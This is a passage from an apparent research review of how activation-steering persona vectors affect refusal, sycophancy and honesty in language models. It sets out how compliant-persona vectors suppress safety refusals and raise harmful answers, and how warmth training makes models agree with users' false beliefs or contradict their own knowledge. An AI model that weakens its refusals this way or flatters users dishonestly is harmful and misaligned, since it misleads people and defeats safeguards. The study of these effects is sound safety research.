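| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Under the first adversarial wording, which the researchers emphasise, R² was at least 0.85 in five models but only 0.02 in Qwen 3B. The overlap can still be relevant in small models, because Qwen 3B had an R² of 0.66 with plain requests and 0.88 with the second wording. Under the first wording, steering changed Qwen 3B's unsafe-answer rate by only 1.4 points on average, so there was almost no change for the cosine to predict. γ₁ was negative in every other case.

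The size of γ₁ depends heavily on the setting. In Qwen 7B, it was −125 with the first adversarial wording and −27 with plain requests. With that adversarial wording, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 to the refusal direction would therefore raise the unsafe-answer rate by about 12.5 points more per unit of strength than a vector at right angles to refusal. With plain requests, the difference would be only 2.7 points.

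The researchers also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. Within the Qwen family, γ₁ became steeper with size under both adversarial wordings, but stayed between −20 and −29 with plain requests. Vector length may explain some of the trend, because the formula for these vectors doesn't normalise them and a longer vector pushes further along r at the same cosine.

These results are correlational. Each line is based on only nine vectors, and those that point away from r might share another property that weakens refusal.

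### What the overlap means for particular traits

The sycophancy vector and the vector for awareness of being a text model pointed away from refusal and raised the unsafe-answer rate. The vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed towards refusal and lowered that rate. The researchers conclude that a vector's effect on safety depends on its geometry, not on the meaning of the behaviour it represents.

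That contrast may be too sharp, since the geometry could reflect meaning. A sycophantic character tends to comply, so a model playing one might well refuse less. The result for opposition to LGBTQ rights looks stranger, but it could arise because r separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and hostile statements about a group may resemble harmful requests. A vector made from such statements could then point towards refusal without making the model any more careful.

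The results on harmless requests support this reading. In the Qwen models, steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights sharply increased false refusals, while steering towards awareness of being a text model reduced them. The first vector seems to make the model refuse more requests of every kind, which lowers the unsafe-answer rate but also makes it less useful. The audit reports false refusals for only these two vectors, chosen from opposite ends of the range, so it doesn't show how well the cosine predicts false refusals for the other vectors.

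### How much does removing the overlap help?

The researchers next subtracted each vector's component along r, using the projection formula from the worked example, and repeated the tests. Because they changed the vectors themselves, this experiment can show that the overlap causes some of the effect. With the first adversarial wording, steering changed Qwen 14B's unsafe-answer rate by an average of 20.6 points before the subtraction and 17.4 points after it, a reduction of about 16%.

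Averaged over the three settings, the reduction was 25% in Llama, 15% in Gemma, 19 to 20% in the three larger Qwen models and 11% in Qwen 3B. The subtraction also shortens the vector, but by too little to explain the result. At a cosine of 0.3, for example, the vector loses less than 5% of its length.

The percentages for plain requests are less reliable because the effects were small to begin with. In Llama, the average change fell from 1.5 percentage points to 1.2, a 25% reduction but a difference of less than half a point.

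The cosine with r thus predicts most of the differences between vectors, while the component along r accounts for only about a fifth of their effect. These results are compatible if a vector that points away from r also tends to weaken refusal in other ways. The researchers offer two explanations for the remaining effect:

- Refusal may depend on several directions, and the corrected vector may still overlap with the others.
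- Later layers may turn the corrected vector back into a push along r.

The audit doesn't test either explanation, but other studies have examined refusal in ways that bear on both.

### How many dimensions does refusal have?

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for regions of activation space where every direction affects refusal. They call such a region a cone, and it contains every direction made by adding positive amounts of a few basic directions. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Directions in the larger cones affected refusal less reliably, especially in small models.

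If refusal depended equally on five directions and a persona vector had a component of −0.2 along each, removing one of these components would remove a fifth of the effect, which is close to what the audit found. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the vectors in the audit overlap so evenly with the directions that affect refusal.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction was enough to control safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and that adding more directions brought little improvement. They also found that directions from different extraction methods could work about equally well. So one direction can be enough to control refusal even if many others would work too. A persona vector might overlap with any of them.

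The same study got different results when a model was instructed to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Even five directions didn't reliably control these refusals. Removing the directions had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers less coherent. Directions for safety refusal barely affected these refusals either.

The two kinds of refusal may differ less than this suggests, because Wang and colleagues found the safety direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, but the general direction by comparing refusing answers with helpful ones. Even so, a surly character who refuses out of unwillingness seems closer to the general kind, so a reluctance vector at right angles to r could still cause false refusals.

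Joad and colleagues studied a wider range of reasons for declining a request. They computed 11 directions from sets of requests that a model should or does decline, such as hate speech, incomplete questions, and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

Adding these different directions nevertheless had similar effects. The researchers tested them on 100 requests that a model should decline and 100 harmless ones, selected so that the unsteered model refused half of each. In the table, the first figure is the refusal rate for requests it should decline and the second is the rate for harmless ones:

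| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Treating the model as a person | 100%, 97% | 88%, 85% | 96%, 100% |
| Questions with no definite answer | 96%, 93% | 97%, 93% | 97%, 90% |
| Incomplete requests | 92%, 94% | 65%, 70% | 50%, 47% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act like a single control for how often the model refuses, and differ mainly in how they make it refuse. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it wasn't human. But they chose steering strengths high enough to produce refusals almost every time, which would make any differences in how often the directions cause refusal hard to see. The direction for incomplete requests was also an exception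 in Qwen, where it had almost no effect.

They explain the similarity using sparse autoencoders, networks that describe an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Different kinds of refusal shared a small core of features and also had features specific to a style or subject, such as legal disclaimers. A reluctance vector might include some of the shared features even if its examples contain no safety refusals. For example, if the grumpy answers used to build the vector often include "I don't know what you're talking about", the vector could make the model refuse more requests of every kind.

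When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that safety refusals and other refusals partly depend on different things.

### How different vectors can have the same effect

Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can still affect refusal through the same parts of a model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how refusal vectors work in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They reproduced 85% of the steering effect by giving only about 10% of the connections between the models' components their steered values.

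An experiment in the Gemma and Llama models compared three refusal vectors, one from a difference of averages and two from different kinds of training. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, but the connections that carried one vector's effect worked almost as well for the others. A random set of connections twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

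Cheng and colleagues also examined attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Attention scores set how much information each token takes from each earlier one, and attention values are that information. Steering lost only about 9% of its effect on average when the researchers kept the scores as they were without steering, but 64% when they did this with the values instead. The refusal vectors therefore seem to work mostly by changing the information that moves between tokens, and much less by changing which tokens the model attends to.

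A vector's direct contribution through these values has the same direction for every request, harmful or harmless, and varies only in size. This could help explain why the vectors in the audit moved unsafe answers and false refusals in opposite directions, since a push towards compliance on every request would increase unsafe answers and reduce false refusals.

These results are causal, but only for vectors designed to control refusal. Cheng and colleagues didn't test persona vectors, so it isn't known whether a vector for warmth or grumpiness uses the same connections. If it does, checking its cosine similarity with a single refusal direction could miss its effect on refusal.

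### Can later layers bring the overlap back?

Adding a vector at right angles to r in one layer may still change the refusal score in the next, because each layer computes its output from the whole activation. In the worked example, the corrected vector (0, 0.96) left the refusal score at 3 but added 3.84 to grumpiness. Suppose a later layer subtracts 0.3 times any added grumpiness from the refusal score. The score then falls by 1.15 to 1.85, and the model answers the harmful request after all.

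Wollschläger and colleagues found causal evidence that directions at right angles can influence each other. They trained a second refusal direction at right angles to the usual one, then removed each in turn from the activations. In later layers, removing one also reduced how strongly the other appeared. The experiment did not test adding persona vectors.

The researchers then searched for directions that didn't influence each other in this way, and found several that still affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model for which they report this test, removing more of these directions at once weakened refusal further, which suggests that they act at least partly separately. These results support both of the audit's explanations, because refusal has several independent directions and later layers can mix directions that start out separate.

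### When a persona stops a refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested whether a persona can block a refusal that the model has already begun to compute. They adopt an account in which earlier layers detect harm and gather this information along the refusal direction, and late layers turn it into a refusal. Zhong and Li steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards a compliant persona in the second half of each network and gave them 313 harmful requests.

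The compliant vector captures more than style, because half of the instructions used to make it told the model to answer fully and the other half told it to withhold information, deflect or refuse. By the actor test, this persona implies weaker refusal. The study is therefore more useful for showing where a persona can affect refusal than for showing that a change of tone would.

To check whether the persona direction was responsible, the researchers removed it from the activations two layers after adding the vector. As a control, they removed a random direction at the same place:

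| | Llama: refusals | Llama: harmful answers | Qwen: refusals | Qwen: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 1.0% | 69.0% | 5.1% |
| Compliant persona | 1.6% | 42.2% | 31.9% | 30.0% |
| Persona direction then removed | 85.9% | 10.2% | 75.7% | 12.8% |
| Random direction then removed | 1.6% | 44.4% | 32.3% | 30.4% |

Removing the persona direction restored most refusals in Llama and all of them in Qwen, while removing a random direction did almost nothing. This is good causal evidence that the persona direction itself suppressed refusals in both models. Removing it at the same layer where the researchers had added it restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, but this is less informative because it mostly cancels the addition. Removing it two layers before the addition didn't help, as one would expect.

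The fall to 1.6% probably overstates how completely Llama stopped refusing. Zhong and Li counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", and labelled an answer "degenerate" if it had no such phrase and wasn't harmful. With steering, 56.2% of Llama's answers got this label. Many may have been incoherent, but some could have been refusals in other words. Even without steering, 25.9% of Qwen's answers counted as degenerate, and it is unlikely that a quarter of its normal answers were nonsense. The rise in Llama's harmful answers from 1.0% to 42.2% is therefore a better measure of the damage.

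The worked example shows that strong steering can cancel the refusal direction even when the cosine similarity between that direction and the persona vector is only −0.28. Zhong and Li argue that the vector can't simply be cancelling the refusal direction, since they found cosines of only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. The cosine doesn't explain everything, though, because the effect was larger in Llama, where the overlap was smaller.

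Zhong and Li also tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction back. Adding it in late layers raised Llama's refusal rate to between 43% and 66%, while adding it earlier left the rate at 2.6%. This fits the idea that the persona acts after the model has computed the refusal. However, the earlier addition may have disrupted the answers in some other way, since one judge model rated 98% of them unsafe while another found almost no harmful information in them. They acknowledge this possibility and rely mainly on the removal test.

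The timing of the effect is also partly a result of the design, because a vector added late in the network can't change what earlier layers have already computed from the request. The study shows that a late change is enough to keep a refusal out of the answer, but a persona that starts earlier, or comes from a prompt, might work differently. A more direct test would measure each request's refusal score in several layers while the persona is active.

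### The model's picture of the user

A steering vector might also affect refusal by changing how the model represents the user. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* reports that models encode a user's apparent knowledge, intent, emotion and beliefs in distinct groups of directions. A prompt's position along these directions predicted whether the model would refuse it.

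This link with refusal is correlational. The researchers changed activations along the directions, but the effect they report is a change in the user profile the model inferred. Even so, a persona often implies a particular listener. For example, a vector for a patient tutor could carry some information about a young or inexperienced student, and the model might then treat a request as though it came from one. This would be less likely if the tutor in the contrast pairs sometimes talked to a child and sometimes to a colleague.

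## Does a change of tone change honesty?

Changing a model's tone can change how accurate it is and how readily it agrees with users, but most of the evidence comes from training and prompting. In one study, training models to be warmer raised their error rate by about 7 percentage points, and by more when users stated false beliefs. A later study found similar drops in accuracy after training without any added warmth, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from warmth. Steering two models towards critical roles made them agree with users less, but the only check on their accuracy used 16 simple claims.

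The studies also differ in whether they measure factual errors, dishonesty or agreement with the user. A sycophantic answer on a matter of opinion may contain no false statement.

### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models to write more warmly and then counted the models' factual errors. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), describes the training data. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations as though the user's closest friend had written them, while keeping the facts the same, and checked 50 of the rewritten answers by hand.

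The test had 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), and 125 about conspiracy theories and similar disinformation. The models answered in their own words. A judge model marked a response wrong only if it gave the listed wrong answer or contradicted the right one.

Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.4 points. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points therefore applies only to some models and conditions.

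The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as a sentence about feeling low, and sometimes a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London", for the capital of France). An error after a wrong belief can be sycophancy as well as a factual error. Warmth training raised errors by 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, compared with 7.6 points when the user didn't. The preprint gives the rise for each model, in percentage points:

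| | Plain question | Wrong belief | Sad user | Sad user with wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

The averages hide large differences between models. On plain questions, warmth training hardly affected the smaller Llama model. Sadness greatly increased the effect in the Llama and Qwen models but reduced it in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. A wrong belief on its own increased the effect in only three of the five models.

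The warm models seem to have kept most of their knowledge. On MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, only Llama-3.1-8B's score fell much, by 8.6 points. Some of the new errors may therefore be dishonest, meaning that the model gave an answer it would reject if asked neutrally. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't ask the models separately what they believed, so their study can't show whether this happened.

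Refusal hardly changed either. On a benchmark of harmful requests, no model's refusal rate moved by more than 2 points. A developer who tested only refusal would have missed the loss of accuracy.

### Is the warmth to blame?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These "cold" models had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals. So training on these conversations doesn't in itself harm accuracy, at least in those three models.

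The cold control may differ from the warm models in more than warmth, though. According to the preprint, cold training made Llama-3.1-70B about 7 points more accurate on plain questions. If a direct style helps a model, the gap between warm and cold models overstates the harm warmth does compared with an ordinary style.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, used a different control, in which the model trains on the original answers with no rewriting. They rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points:

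| | TruthfulQA: no rewriting | TruthfulQA: warm | TriviaQA: no rewriting | TriviaQA: warm | MedQA: no rewriting | MedQA: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9 | −9 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −3 | −2 | −14 | −5 | −10 | −9 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points across the nine comparisons without rewriting, and by 5.9 points with warm rewriting. The warm wording didn't increase the average loss, but it lowered Llama's and Qwen's TriviaQA accuracy by another 4 points each.

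Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to distribution shift, since the models were trained on long conversations but tested on single factual questions. The control shows that the loss can occur without warm wording, but it doesn't show that this mismatch is the cause. Another possible cause is that the original answers were worse than those the models would have given.

The two controls seem to conflict, since training without warmth was harmless in one study and harmful in the other. Model size may explain part of the difference. The cold control used GPT-4o and models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, while the only model in the earlier study that lost general knowledge had 8 billion. Shi and colleagues also trained on about ten times as many conversations.

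The two studies also used different tests. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas the earlier study found losses in free-text answers but almost none on multiple-choice MMLU. A multiple-choice test might miss an effect that appears only in conversation.

Shi and colleagues also did not combine factual questions with a user's false belief, the condition that most clearly links warmth to sycophancy. Their sycophancy test asked about opinions, and the original Llama model already sided with the user 96% of the time, so warmth could not have raised that rate much. They did add emotional remarks to factual questions. On TriviaQA, these remarks lowered the original Llama model's score by 4 points and a warm version's by 5, which is little evidence that warm models are more sensitive to emotion.

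Both studies could be right. Small models may lose accuracy after training on these conversations in any style, while larger ones may lose it only when the style is warm. Researchers could test this by training the same large models on the original, warm and cold versions of the answers, then asking them open questions with and without a false belief.

Even then, they wouldn't know whether a steering vector for warmth would cause the same errors, fewer or none. Fine-tuning on thousands of answers can teach a model anything those answers have in common, including habits unrelated to tone, and a vector has confounds of its own.

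### Honesty and accuracy can change separately

Shi and colleagues also measured honesty more directly, using prompts from the MASK benchmark. For this experiment, they fine-tuned the models on 4,803 examples from the same subjects as the tests, such as maths and medicine. One version answered everything warmly. The other adapted its tone, and was direct about maths, firm when correcting a user, professional about medicine and warm only when giving emotional support. These were the shares of honest answers:

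| | Original | Warm throughout | Adapted tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Honesty fell in all three models that were warm throughout, even though their scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA changed by no more than 3 points. The warm models seem to have known as much as before but contradicted that knowledge more often. These results fit poorly with the paper's title, according to which empathy is not to blame.

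The result has several limits. The experiment used only 125 prompts, so the 9-point fall in Qwen could be due to chance, although the 23-point fall in Llama is too large for that. It had no version with a neutral tone throughout, so warmth may not have caused the whole fall. The adapted version was also trained on examples of firmly correcting a user, which may have helped more than the reduced warmth did. After training on the ChatGPT conversations, the warm models were 2 to 15 points more honest than those trained without rewriting.

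The test may also measure more than honesty. One prompt asks for a persuasive article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that writes the article contradicts its belief, but it is also doing what the user asked, as a ghostwriter would. A warm model might score badly because it is more willing to do what users ask, in which case its score would partly reflect how rarely it refuses.

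Shi and colleagues found a smaller effect when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to be more empathetic using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Honesty fell from 26% to 20% and TriviaQA accuracy from 35% to 29%, while TruthfulQA accuracy stayed at 77%. They did only one training run, and the fall in honesty is small enough to be due to chance.

### Asking for warmth in a prompt

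Prompting a model to be warm has less consistent effects than training it to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues took two models without the warmth training and gave them a system prompt with much the same instructions they had used to rewrite the answers. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate rose 4 points on plain questions and 9 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Llama-3.1-70B's error rate fell 4 points on plain questions and stayed about the same when the user stated a wrong belief.

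Shi and colleagues compared eight system prompts in two other models. The minimal prompt asked for concise answers without emotional language, and the friend prompt was the one from the earlier study. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better:

| | GPT-4o-mini: TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MASK honesty | Llama-3.1-8B: TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MASK honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 82.0 | 73.2 | 12.0 | 74.3 | 66.4 | 50.4 |
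| Extreme empathy | 81.1 | 72.0 | 51.2 | 67.7 | 70.2 | 48.0 |
| Closest friend | 80.9 | 62.0 | 44.0 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 38.4 |
| Accuracy first | 85.3 | 73.0 | 66.4 | 79.9 | 68.0 | 84.8 |

The friend prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score by 11 points, but the extreme empathy prompt lowered it by only 1, although a judge rated its answers as more empathetic. Warmth alone therefore can't explain the loss. The friend prompt's chatty style may be responsible, particularly since TriviaQA was scored by exact match, which can mark a correct answer wrong if the wording differs.

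The two prompts made Llama's answers almost equally empathetic, but the friend prompt lowered its TruthfulQA score by 10 points more than the other did. The test was multiple choice, so the wording of the answers can't explain the difference. Prompts that produce similarly empathetic answers can evidently have different effects on accuracy.

Both warm prompts made GPT-4o-mini more honest on MASK, perhaps because a model playing a caring persona is less likely to write disinformation. The friend prompt made Llama less honest. Both models scored highest on honesty with the accuracy-first prompt, which allowed warmth but told the model never to agree with a wrong claim. Even so, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user on 89% of opinion questions and Llama on 77%.

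### Agreeable personas in 13 models

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested whether agreeable personas are more sycophantic. They prompted 13 open models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, to play 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model first rated how agreeable each persona was, using a 40-item questionnaire. It then responded in character to 4,950 opinions that ended with a question such as "Don't you agree?"

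The study measures agreement with opinions and, despite its title, doesn't test whether the answers are true. An automatic scorer looked for key phrases and gave 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more. The table shows four of those nine, followed by the four models with no effect or the reverse:

| | Correlation between agreeableness and agreement | Agreement with no persona | Average agreement with a persona |
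|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 36% | 5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 12% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 46% | 29% |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 37% | 59% |
| Yi 6B | −0.29 | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 39% | 40% |

An effect can be small even when the correlation is strong. In Llama, the more agreeable half of the personas agreed with users only about 8 percentage points more often than the other half, judging by the effect size and spread that Shah and colleagues report. In GPT-OSS, the same calculation shows the more agreeable half agreeing less often, by under 2 points. The paper's abstract gives an effect size of 2.33 standard deviations, but the largest in its results table is 1.28.

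In three of the four exceptions, the model may have failed to tell the personas apart. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything. Like Gemma and Yi, it gave all the characters fairly similar agreeableness scores. GPT-OSS did distinguish between the personas, so it is a better counterexample. It was also the largest model tested. Larger models might therefore respond differently, but one model isn't enough to establish that.

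Adding a persona reduced agreement in most of the models. The researchers express this with a score they call the trait-truthfulness gap:

gap = (agreement with the persona − agreement without one) × (1 + agreeableness)

Agreeableness is scored from 0 to 1, so it can make the gap larger but can't change its sign. In Llama, 99% of the personas had a negative gap, so almost all, including the agreeable ones, agreed with users less than the default assistant persona did. In Gemma, 95% had a positive gap. A designer should therefore compare a persona with the unmodified model as well as with other personas.

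### Steering towards critical roles

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. The vectors came from the library released with *The Assistant Axis*. Each contrasts a role with the default assistant persona, and none was made to reduce sycophancy. For comparison, the researchers also made a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 multiple-choice pairs and steered the models by subtracting it.

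The test used 300 philosophy questions. In each one, the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches it. The researchers measured sycophancy as

s = log p(answer that matches the user's opinion) − log p(other answer)

where p is the probability the model gives to each answer. A fall of 0.7 in s roughly halves the odds that the model sides with the user. The table gives the change in s, then the change in how often the model chose the matching answer, in percentage points:

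| | Gemma: change in s | Gemma: change in rate | Qwen: change in s | Qwen: change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy vector subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random vectors (average) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three roles lowered s 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. The Gemma result is more convincing because every role had a clearly larger effect than random vectors of the same length and strength. In Qwen, the random vectors' effects varied so much that the roles' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond their average. Part of the effect in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model.

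Each role vector had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.17 with the sycophancy vector. As with refusal, a persona vector can change a behaviour without being closely aligned with the vector made for that behaviour.

A role's name also doesn't reliably predict its effect. Steering Gemma towards two other roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy, but the researchers had to steer Qwen away from them to get the same result. They left these roles out of the main averages, so those averages overstate how consistent critical roles are.

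Steering Gemma towards roles that sound accommodating (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator) changed s by 0.1 or less. Qwen was not a fair test, because it already sided with the user 84% of the time and the Pacifist vector made it repeat itself. These roles are the closest the study comes to a warm persona, and the results show no sign that steering towards one makes a model much more sycophantic.

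### More accurate or only more contrary?

A model that agrees less isn't necessarily more accurate, because it may also reject claims that are true. Suppose that half of users' claims are true, and that a model agrees with 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. These invented figures show two ways in which steering could reduce its agreement:

| | Agrees with true claims | Agrees with false claims | Correct overall |
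|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 90% | 60% | 65% |
| More contrary | 60% | 30% | 65% |
| More accurate | 90% | 30% | 80% |

A test that used only false claims would give both steered models the same score. The philosophy questions can't distinguish them either, because they have no agreed answers. They do give some evidence against reflexive disagreement, since a model that disagreed reflexively would agree with users less than half the time. When steered towards Skeptic, Gemma agreed with users about 50% of the time and Qwen about 66%. However, Gemma strongly favoured whichever answer came first. Each question appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would also score 50%.

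Kelkar and colleagues checked whether steering made Qwen contrary by giving it eight true claims and eight false ones, such as "water is a chemical element". With the Skeptic or Judge vector, Qwen gave the correct fact all 16 times. With Devil's Advocate, it did so 13 times, and the other three answers were unclear. Qwen had also got all 16 right without steering, so the test couldn't have shown an improvement. The vectors made the model agree less, but there is no evidence that they made it more accurate.

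The test is also too small to rule out a moderate rise in contrariness. A model that wrongly rejected one true claim in five would still accept all eight about 17% of the time. The random-vector control is uninformative because the researchers applied it at ten times the strength of the role vectors, and it produced only repetitive text.

The grading has weaknesses too. An AI reviewer graded saved excerpts, most of them cut off at 500 characters, and was not blinded to which vector had produced each one. The reviewer replaced a keyword scorer that had marked only 12 of the unsteered model's answers correct, partly because the scorer counted correct answers containing "As an AI" as refusals. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* also relied on keywords, so some of its agreement rates may contain similar errors.

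There is even less direct evidence on steering for tone. The vectors for emotion and literary style described earlier hardly changed the style of factual answers, so we can't use them to tell whether a change of tone affects accuracy. The Skeptic and Judge roles imply doubt, so by the actor test a drop in agreement is part of the character. A dry or grumpy tone doesn't imply doubt in the same way, so a model that sounds more critical may still accept the user's mistake.

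## Can style be changed while safety behaviour is held fixed?

Nobody has yet shown that a model can take on a new style while its refusals and honesty stay the same. Researchers have tried steering fewer parts of the model, steering only on certain requests, and limiting how far the model can move from its default assistant persona. Most of these methods were designed to control refusal, and nobody has tested them with a persona vector. The one method designed for style was tested for writing quality and ability, but not for refusal.

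An engineer can also improve the vector itself, by using cleaner contrast pairs or by subtracting its refusal component. However, the subtraction typically undid only 15 to 25% of the effect on safety. The other methods change where, when or how strongly a vector acts.

### Steering fewer parts of the model

Each layer's attention part consists of smaller units called heads, which each add their output to the residual stream. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, suspected that strong steering makes text incoherent because the residual stream carries so much besides the persona. So they looked for the heads where a persona first appears and steered only those.

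They used Anthropic's pipeline to make vectors for six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a helpless "loser" persona. In the early layers, a persona's direction in the residual stream changed gradually. It then turned sharply at the attention part of one layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B) and stayed much the same afterwards. The researchers scored every head in that layer:

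score = (the head's contribution to the persona vector) · (the persona vector for the whole attention part)

If the vector for the whole attention part is (4, 0), a head that contributes (3, 1) scores 12 and a head that contributes (0, 2) scores 0. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for every trait.

Izawa and colleagues compared places to steer by the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above, out of 100. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads reached 60.7, while steering the residual stream at the end of the layer reached 17.8. They tested each trait twice, once strengthening it and once suppressing it. Steering the heads worked best in 11 of the 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of the 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were the tests that strengthened evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

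A designer can therefore probably get a stronger character for the same loss of coherence. Whether the character is also safer is unknown, because the paper's main tests include no harmful requests and don't measure false refusal. They cover coherence, general knowledge, fluency and instruction following.

Izawa and colleagues call these units "Style Modulation Heads", but the same three heads affect evil and sycophancy as well as humour. When the researchers switched off these heads and similar ones in nearby layers, a prompted persona became much weaker while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable, which is some evidence that the heads are separate from knowledge. But steering the three heads could still make the model more sycophantic if a humour vector also contained some sycophancy, so this result doesn't show that style is separate from safety.

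The same experiments show that MMLU is a poor check for damage from steering. For every trait except hallucination, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths that made the model's writing incoherent. The method may be harder to use in larger models, because in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, heads of this kind appeared in several layers instead of one.

### Steering only on some requests

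An engineer could also switch the persona off when a request looks harmful. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, developed a switch of this kind, called CAST. They used it to make models refuse harmful requests, so using it for style is an inference, although they suggest that it could control other features of a model's output. It works in three steps:

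1. Record the model's activations for prompts that meet a condition, such as being harmful, and for prompts that don't.
2. Find the direction that best separates the two groups, called the condition vector.
3. Measure how closely each new prompt's activation aligns with the condition vector, and steer the answer only if the result passes a threshold.

The operation is

h′ = h + fλv

where f is 1 if the prompt meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The engineer has to search for the layer and threshold that best separate the two groups. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the best choice was layer 7 with a threshold of 0.048.

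CAST worked well on requests similar to those used to build it. With it, three small models refused 83 to 91% of 450 new harmful requests and only 2 to 6% of 500 new harmless ones.

CAST can fail badly on other subjects. When Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied it to three models in *AlphaSteer*, all three scored 0% on two sets of maths problems. The researchers think that the switch mistook the problems for harmful requests, so the models refused them. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested two models that scored 32 to 83% on maths without steering and 0.4 to 3% with CAST.

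Both groups were comparing CAST with their own methods and may not have found its best settings. The appendix to *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* warns that the results are highly sensitive to these settings. It also explains that CAST checks the condition only once, as the model reads the prompt, so a mistake affects the whole answer.

For a persona, the cost of a mistake depends on how the engineer uses the switch:

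| | A harmful request looks harmless | A harmless request looks harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Persona only on requests that look harmless | The persona may weaken refusal | The model answers out of character |
| Persona always on, with a refusal vector added when a request looks harmful | The persona may weaken refusal | The model refuses |

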